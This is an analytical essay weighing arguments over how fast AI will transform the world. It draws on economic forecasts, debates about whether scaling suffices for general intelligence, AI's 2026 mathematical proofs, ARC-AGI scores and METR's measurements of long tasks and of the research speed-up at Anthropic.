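Someone can reject every argument that minds are too hard to build and still doubt that AI will transform the world within a few years. The philosopher Dan Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, applies it to three claims that he finds common among people who work on AI and its safety:

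1. Recursive self-improvement is imminent. Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. Superintelligence is imminent. That process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every intellectual task.
3. Transformation is imminent. Superintelligence will change the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into ten years.

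For Williams, a responsible skeptic does not call current systems fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. He accepts METR's measurements and notes that a mathematician working with Claude has just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks the people he criticizes are right about AI's direction and doubts only the speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual. He also concedes that no skeptical argument he knows of is decisive, so governments and companies have to allow for the possibility that the optimists are right.

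He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so we should not expect the largest and fastest transformation in history in any particular decade. This is reasonable, but it only sets the starting probability. Someone who starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it is not should raise their estimate to about 17%. Staying skeptical after the progress of 2026 requires a more specific reason why capable AI would change the world slowly.

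### From an invention to a changed economy

Arvind Narayanan, whom Williams lists among the responsible skeptics, has supplied one with his colleague Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They write that to call it normal "is not to understate its impact". They mean that its effects will depend on a series of steps that each take time, and Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each:

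| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps |
| Adaptation | People and organizations change how they work | Extreme personalization |

How quickly AI changes the world depends mostly on the slowest step. Suppose invention and innovation take two years each, early adoption takes six and adaptation takes 15, for a total of 25 years. If AI makes the first two steps ten times as fast, the total falls only to 21.4 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be longest in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, because institutions and regulators limit how fast that work can change.

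Electricity, a case the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1990, shows how long adaptation can take. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The large gains came after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

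This argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world to change slowly even if the models are excellent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they found it strange that interest in their essay grew after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. A reader who agreed with them because one model was weak had misunderstood their argument. Because no laboratory advance counts against their position, it is more robust than a forecast that AI will "hit a wall", but also harder to test. A rapid rise in output across many industries, within a few years of the AI that made it possible, would count against it.

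*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The logic is right, because electricity could not help factory owners redesign their factories, whereas a capable AI might advise on its own adoption, write the software that connects it to a company's records and train the staff. If it shortened the 15-year step in the example to five years, the total would fall from 25 years to 15, a much bigger reduction than faster invention could bring. But an AI cannot grant itself a medical license, and managers may not take its advice.

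### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March, tested how widely people hold this middle view. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public.

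Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can cut years of research to months or days. The average economist gave these scenarios 39%, 47% and 14%. Each person then forecast US economic growth, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP):

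| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth was already about 2.4%, so no group expected much change overall. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists' forecast for mid-century is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Still, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. If AI advances rapidly, the economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by then, with AI causing roughly half of the fall.

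AI company staff differed less from economists than their employers' public statements would suggest. If AI advances rapidly, economists expected unemployment of 6% in 2050, while the combined group of company staff and policy researchers expected 8%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The main results don't separate company staff from the policy researchers, so the gap for company staff alone could be wider.

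The economists' most common reason for modest forecasts was that new technologies, such as electricity, cars and personal computers, take a long time to affect productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, they also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. The delay is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when AI that surpassed people in 2030 would have been available for 20 years. The forecast of 3.5% therefore depends mainly on the other obstacles lasting.

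Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, 16% from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economics and not about AI, contrary to what the economist Tom Cunningham had argued.

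But this result arises partly because most of the economists expected the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth. Two economists who gave that scenario chances of 10% and 40% would therefore differ by just 0.3 points in their overall forecasts. The probability would matter far more to someone who thinks such AI would bring growth of 20% a year. The study is also limited because only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and because the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person may have imagined much stronger AI than another.

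The slow scenario already looks out of date for software. AI now often completes week-long programming tasks, though household robots lag far behind. But updating the scenarios might not change the economic forecasts. In a separate LEAP panel survey in February 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in the main study, and still forecast growth of 2.5%.

### The effect on US output so far

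In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom in data centers had added to US output by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count toward US output. The boom by itself had therefore made GDP only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.6% higher including the rise in share prices that came with it.

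These figures count what companies and shareholders spend because of AI, but not any gains in workers' productivity. Furman sees early signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large", and warns that his estimates come from a single model. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds small effects on productivity so far, and reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

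In a July interview reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (roughly, "Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman expected growth in output per hour of work to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He thought that perhaps a tenth of firms had already made large gains. Others had become less productive for now because they had hired people to work out how to use AI before getting anything from it. These firms are still adapting to AI, which suggests that productivity could keep rising for years even if the models stopped improving.

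Small effects from AI in 2026 fit both views, so they do not show which side is right about the 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small effects because adaptation is slow, while forecasters who expect a sudden transformation think it will start only once AI can do nearly all of the research that improves AI.

### If AI can do the research

Optimists mainly reply that AI able to do research could remove the obstacles, for example by inventing cheaper power plants or better robots. In the March study, the respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 often expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle the others named. Karger and colleagues cite the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who in 2023 reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, higher output pays for more computers, the computers run more AI researchers,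 and their discoveries raise output again.

In these models, growth can keep accelerating. At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in 20 years. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the next two would take ten and five years, and an endless series of doublings would fit into 40 years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but the economy could become many times larger first.

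How quickly AI changes the world depends on how much of the work it can speed up. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether patients who take it live longer. If a tenth of the time a project takes cannot be shortened, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is. Skeptics are right that such bottlenecks rule out an instant transformation. But even a fivefold speedup in science would be an enormous change, and it would be hard to reconcile with the economists' forecasts.

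The argument from slow adoption is weakest against the first of Williams's three claims. AI companies use their own systems as soon as they work and need no regulator's permission to write code with them. METR's estimate of a recent speed-up at Anthropic fits this. Recursive self-improvement could therefore be well under way inside a few companies while hospitals and schools have barely changed. It would still need computer chips, and a very capable AI would still face delays outside the laboratory.

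### Multiplying ten guesses

Skeptics can be overconfident about dates as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 chances of roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI, and both expected stunning progress. They defined transformative AGI strictly, as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and at large scale. They then listed ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

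| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
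| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The result is also extremely sensitive to the inputs:

| Chance of each of ten steps | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
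| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Nobody can tell whether the chance of building enough chip factories by 2043 is 60% or 80%, but if every step is off by that ratio, the overall probability changes 18-fold. An error in a single step can also matter a lot. The 16% chance for running costs relies on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra used. If AGI needs far less computation and that chance is really 80%, the overall probability rises to 2%.

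Multiplying the steps' individual probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research goes very well, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and a 70% chance that it goes badly, in which case each has a 45% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%, but the true chance of all ten succeeding is 18%, because in the good case nearly every step succeeds. A forecaster who accounted for the earlier successes would raise the estimate from 60% for the first step to about 95% for the tenth.

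Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this problem. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today, but also that it would face more risk of war and regulation, which is a fair reason to lower some of the later numbers. Their estimate for robots seems too low, however. They gave only a 60% chance of good, cheap robots in a world that already has affordable AGI able to learn faster than people, although such an AGI could work on the robots. The best defense of their estimate is that the AGI might arrive only a year or two before the deadline.

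Their forecast could still come true, since their definition is demanding and 2043 is 17 years away. But ten rough guesses cannot justify a figure as low as 0.4%. An optimist could use the same method to list ten obstacles that must all persist to prevent AGI by 2043, give each an 80% chance of persisting, and conclude that the chance of no AGI is only 11%.

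## Whether general intelligence can be built without understanding it

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 60% chance that researchers would invent the algorithms for AGI by 2043. Any such estimate depends on whether people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. If they do, AGI has to wait for a science of the mind, which nobody is close to having. But if engineers can train a network until it is generally intelligent without knowing how it works inside, ignorance about the mind is no reason to expect a delay.

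### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of training over design. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he described a pattern that recurred across fields in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their knowledge of a subject into a program, which helped at first. Then progress leveled off, and somebody overtook them with a general method that contained less knowledge but could use far more computing power. Sutton thought two kinds of method could keep improving with more computing power: search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning.

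His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, the US defense research agency sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation. Go comes close to a controlled experiment. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was first trained on games between strong human players. In 2017 DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat the older program 100 games to none.

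Sutton agrees with Yudkowsky that the contents of a mind are extremely complicated, but he draws the opposite practical conclusion. He thinks that because the complexity is endless, people should build in only the methods that let a machine discover it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that these systems still contained human knowledge. The networks that recognize photographs work well partly because a person designed them to detect an object wherever it appears in the picture. He is right, but that one design choice replaced a great many handwritten rules about edges and shapes. A bigger weakness is that Sutton chose four tasks on which a program is easy to score, because it wins or loses the game, or gets the word right or wrong. His examples are also little help in predicting timing, since search won at chess thirty years after Simon and Newell's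 deadline.

### Why Sutton doubts language models

Sutton doubts that language models will lead to AGI, although people often cite his bitter lesson as a reason to expect it. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no real goals of their own. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls them an "amazing scientific breakthrough" and both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They got much better as companies used more computing power, but they depend on text that people wrote, and the internet is finite. He estimates that the skillful use of language makes up 20% to 25% of intelligence.

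His main complaint is that the models stop learning once they go into use. A chatbot can use whatever is in the current conversation, and it can keep notes, but its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. Engineers can't simply leave the training switched on, because adjusting a network to fit one new example tends to damage what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks two changes would cure it:

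1. Give every weight its own learning speed, and have the network learn those speeds. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrives.
2. Keep adding new units with random weights, so that the network always has fresh material for new ideas.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that learns continually. He considers a complete mind "within reach", so he is optimistic about AGI even though he is pessimistic about one way of building it.

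Fixed weights have turned out to matter less than his argument suggests, since models with fixed weights now complete programming tasks that take a person a working week. They may matter more on longer jobs, because an employee who has spent a year at a company knows things that nobody wrote down, and an AI that never learns on the job would lack that knowledge. Javed also mentions a partial exception, a code-completion model from the company Cursor that is updated using data from its many users.

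Sutton goes too far when he says that no AI has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this in 2019. Without being told how the pieces move, it learned to predict what mattered about future positions in chess and Go, and it chose its moves by searching through those predictions. Javed's claim is easier to defend. He says that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself. A traveler uses abstractions when planning a flight between two cities without thinking about each step through the airport.

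### What LeCun, Marcus and Chollet think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal model of how the world behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions and to plan. He would train it largely on video and have it predict an abstract description of what happens next rather than every pixel. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that scaling up large language models would not be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta to start a company that builds world models.

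One of his arguments is that text leaves out everyday physics. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could correctly answer what happens to the object.

LeCun's other argument is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, then:

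chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

Newer models often notice a mistake in their own reasoning and go back to fix it, so it is wrong to assume that a model can never recover from an error. Under that assumption, an error rate of one in a thousand per token would give an answer of 1,000 tokens a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

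Gary Marcus believes that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, so he has long favored hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. He based this belief on an experiment described in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), in which he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers. Every number in the training examples was even and so ended in 0. When he gave the network an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. A person would have worked out the rule "copy whatever you see", but the network had learned only the pattern in its examples.

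In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which was badly timed, since ChatGPT came out eight months later. By July 2025 he was arguing that the newest models had vindicated his view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic tools, because they write and run computer code. He has a point. A language model that runs a program to multiply two large numbers is more reliable than one that multiplies them unaided. But engineers only had to provide the tool and train the model to use it, without working out a theory of how symbols and networks fit together in a mind.

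François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argues that most tests measure skill rather than intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. A program that plays chess superbly after millions of games has shown skill, but not necessarily intelligence. Chollet thought that language models couldn't adapt on the spot to a task unlike those in their training. He proposed combining neural networks with a search for short programs that solve the new task. In 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, because the latest models had begun to adapt on the spot.

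These critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. LeCun, for example, does not share Marcus's view that developers have to build in symbols. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because at most some of them have identified a real obstacle.

### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". More than 60% also thought that human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. According to The Decoder's summary, the gaps listed in the report include long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, and an understanding of cause and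 effect.

The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered questions about robots and other AI with a body, and AAAI warns that this group selected itself.

The wording of the question causes more trouble. It doesn't define "current approaches", and the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A respondent could have counted this as scaling an old approach or as a new one. The question also didn't cover how soon anyone would find what was missing, so a researcher who thought one more breakthrough was needed and expected it in 2027 would have belonged to the 76%.

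### AI's mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a hard test for the claim that trained networks cannot reason, because a proof has to be correct at every step. In 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous open results:

| Date | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes: can the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions break down? | Yes, they sometimes "blow up" |
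| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis: do the prime numbers stay as close to their expected pattern as Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture implies? | Yes |
| December 2 | Invariant subspace problem: does every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional (separable, complex) Hilbert space map some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself? | No |

OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents on an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. By the next day, it had passed several independent checking programs.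 Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, and a version of it also passed computer checks, according to a December 2026 post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

The Riemann proof is a good test of LeCun's formula. If Claude made a fatal error in only one line per million, its chance of getting through 17 million lines without one would be about 1 in 24 million. Claude succeeded because it could correct its errors. Lean rejects any step that does not follow from what came before, so an AI can try a step, see it fail and try another. This worked for known theorems too. Anthropic reports that in 11 days Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

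But this also limits what the results show about general ability. A checker judges each of the AI's attempts automatically and almost perfectly, as the rules of Go do, and most jobs have nothing like it. A manager who reorganizes a department cannot run a program to find out whether the plan is right. Sutton made the same point to Sequoia Capital when he said that the machine already has the rules in mathematics and games but would have to learn them for the rest of the world. AI is weaker at judging which research is worth doing, where no such checker exists.

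People also contributed some of the ideas. Most experts had ignored a term in the Navier–Stokes equations that represents an outside force on the fluid. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, realized they might be able to use that term to make the equations break down, and later work with AI built on their method, according to Scientific American. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), however, quotes Alpöge's statement about the Riemann hypothesis that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

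Some critics object that these proofs explain nothing. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that a proof has to give people insight, so this one hardly counts as a proof.

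They have identified a real loss for mathematics, but we can infer little from it about whether AI can reason. The theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument, and the proof could not have been copied from a training text, because no earlier proof existed. The invariant subspace proof also shows that AI does not always need millions of lines to prove a theorem. Claude did not always need a person to set the exact target, either. In August 2026 it failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function while trying. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it.

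But besides finding proofs, mathematicians choose problems, explain results and work out which ideas matter. Terence Tao has argued that the profession should now give more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first. Publication is already changing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that authors were using Lean to claim a theorem before writing an explanation people could read.

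### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

In 2019 Chollet published ARC-AGI, a test he designed to match his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles require almost no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help much.

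On Chollet's ARC puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% four years later. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power. This was a large step toward what Chollet said was missing, though OpenAI had trained the model on many of the public practice puzzles. The extra computing power also matters, because Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns efficiency and a person solves most of these puzzles in a minute or two.

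ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has harder puzzles that combine several rules. The leading models scored in the low single digits at first, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small video games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim of each game. People could complete all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1%. That figure exaggerates the gap, because the scoring squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves. An AI that finishes a level in ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for it, not 10%. The launch scores are also a poor guide to what AI can do in December. They came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to 85% in less than a year.

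The three tests support Chollet's claim that the models of 2020 to 2024 could barely learn an unfamiliar task on the spot. AI companies have since solved most of the first two tests by training models to reason at length, which is evidence against the idea that fixing this weakness would take a theory of intelligence. A high score on the third test would be better evidence of general learning, because the player has to explore. But each game is small, follows fixed rules and takes minutes, while an unfamiliar job can take months to learn.

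### Where the recent gains came from

Better methods have contributed more to AI's improvement than additional chips have, so progress may not have to slow when companies run out of money for chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated, and some of these models advanced the frontier.

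Ho and colleagues measured this from outside the companies in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Old and new models seldom take the same tests, so the researchers put models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model of ability C, taking a test of difficulty D, gets a score of:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here e is the constant 2.718, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability on that test. If enough models have taken some of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores. The researchers could then compare how much computation models of equal ability from different years had needed, and they estimated that the requirement falls about sixfold a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, a 216-fold reduction. Epoch AI's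 earlier estimate, that the requirement halves every eight months, would give only a 23-fold reduction over three years.

These gains are consistent with the bitter lesson, because Sutton never said that computing power was enough. He told Sequoia Capital that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they get better with more computation. Most of the recent improvements are of this kind. Researchers have found better ways to choose training data, reward correct reasoning, and use only part of a network for each word, all without having to explain how people think. They usually find out what works by running experiments, which is one reason Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

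The critics rightly reply that some of the gains come from human experts who write practice problems, grade answers and decide which computer-generated data is worth using. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Computer-generated data can't train it until a specialist works out what that data should look like. If every occupation needs this kind of preparation, AI will reach them one at a time, and some may take many years. An AI that could prepare its own training for an unfamiliar job would remove this limit.

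### What would count against each side

The case for training without understanding would weaken if companies kept adding computing power and improving their methods for several years while AI stopped getting better at work that no program can check. It would weaken further if a system with a deliberately designed component, such as LeCun's world model, then outperformed language models using less computation. Neither has happened, but progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a long stall was least likely because programs can check much of the work.

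The strongest evidence against the critics would be a network of the present kind that started an unfamiliar job, learned from ordinary experience for several months, and became as good as an experienced employee. The result would count only if its builders had not added a new mechanism for memory or planning, or prepared training data for that job. A program that proves theorems or finishes a week of programming does not meet this standard.

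Both sides would have to decide in advance what counts as a new ingredient. Suppose a company finds a way to update a model's weights every night without making it forget. Sutton could say this was the continual learning he asked for, while an optimist could call it one more improvement in training. Either way, it would bring AGI closer. The critics may therefore be right that something is missing but wrong to expect a long wait, and Chollet's estimate is five years.

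## Whether test results carry over to real work

AI has improved fastest at work that a program can check, such as proofs and computer code. Trend-based optimists expect it to improve in the same way at work that no program can check, and their dates for AGI depend on this. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart of time horizons on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. But METR itself wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI could not yet reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world impact.

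### Longer tasks

The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the scores. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares METR's results before and after it enlarged its test that January. For models released since 2023, the time horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets had most of their tasks in common. The new set lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

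The doubling time of about 3.6 months comes from the November 20 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks they estimated would take people far longer. That figure is the best available measurement of how quickly AI is improving at long, well-specified tasks, but the human times are least certain for the longest tasks. The update's title says that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

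### Tests of judgment

METR also tried to test skills that AI would need to run a research program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

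METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none was useful, unless a design can barely pass and still not be worth running. Grades like these have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

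METR saw a similar weakness when it tested individual models. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which completed some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. In November, METR (2026) reported that the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than an earlier Claude model on tasks that a program can check. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

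A separate test of judgment, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

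With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model's judgment is worse than chance. The test is too small to rank the models or to show that newer ones have got worse. But if the estimate of 77% for people is right, the gap between that and the best model's 60% is probably not due to chance. The newer models are much better at programming but evidently not much better at judging proposals, though a forecaster who treated test scores as a measure of general ability would expect them to be.

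### The speed-up at Anthropic

An AI company could still make faster progress if AI did the programming and people made the judgments. METR investigated this at Anthropic and published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation lasted 11 weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

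The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
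| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row is a reason for caution. METR suggests it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures understated its models' performance, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that the current models get close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

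METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but that does not show that AI was, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. There is also no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. The researchers METR interviewed described only "signs of life" of AI making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

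METR's estimate covers only how fast the models improve on well-specified tasks, and METR calls the connection to wider abilities uncertain. News reports made the finding sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, that it said could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work.

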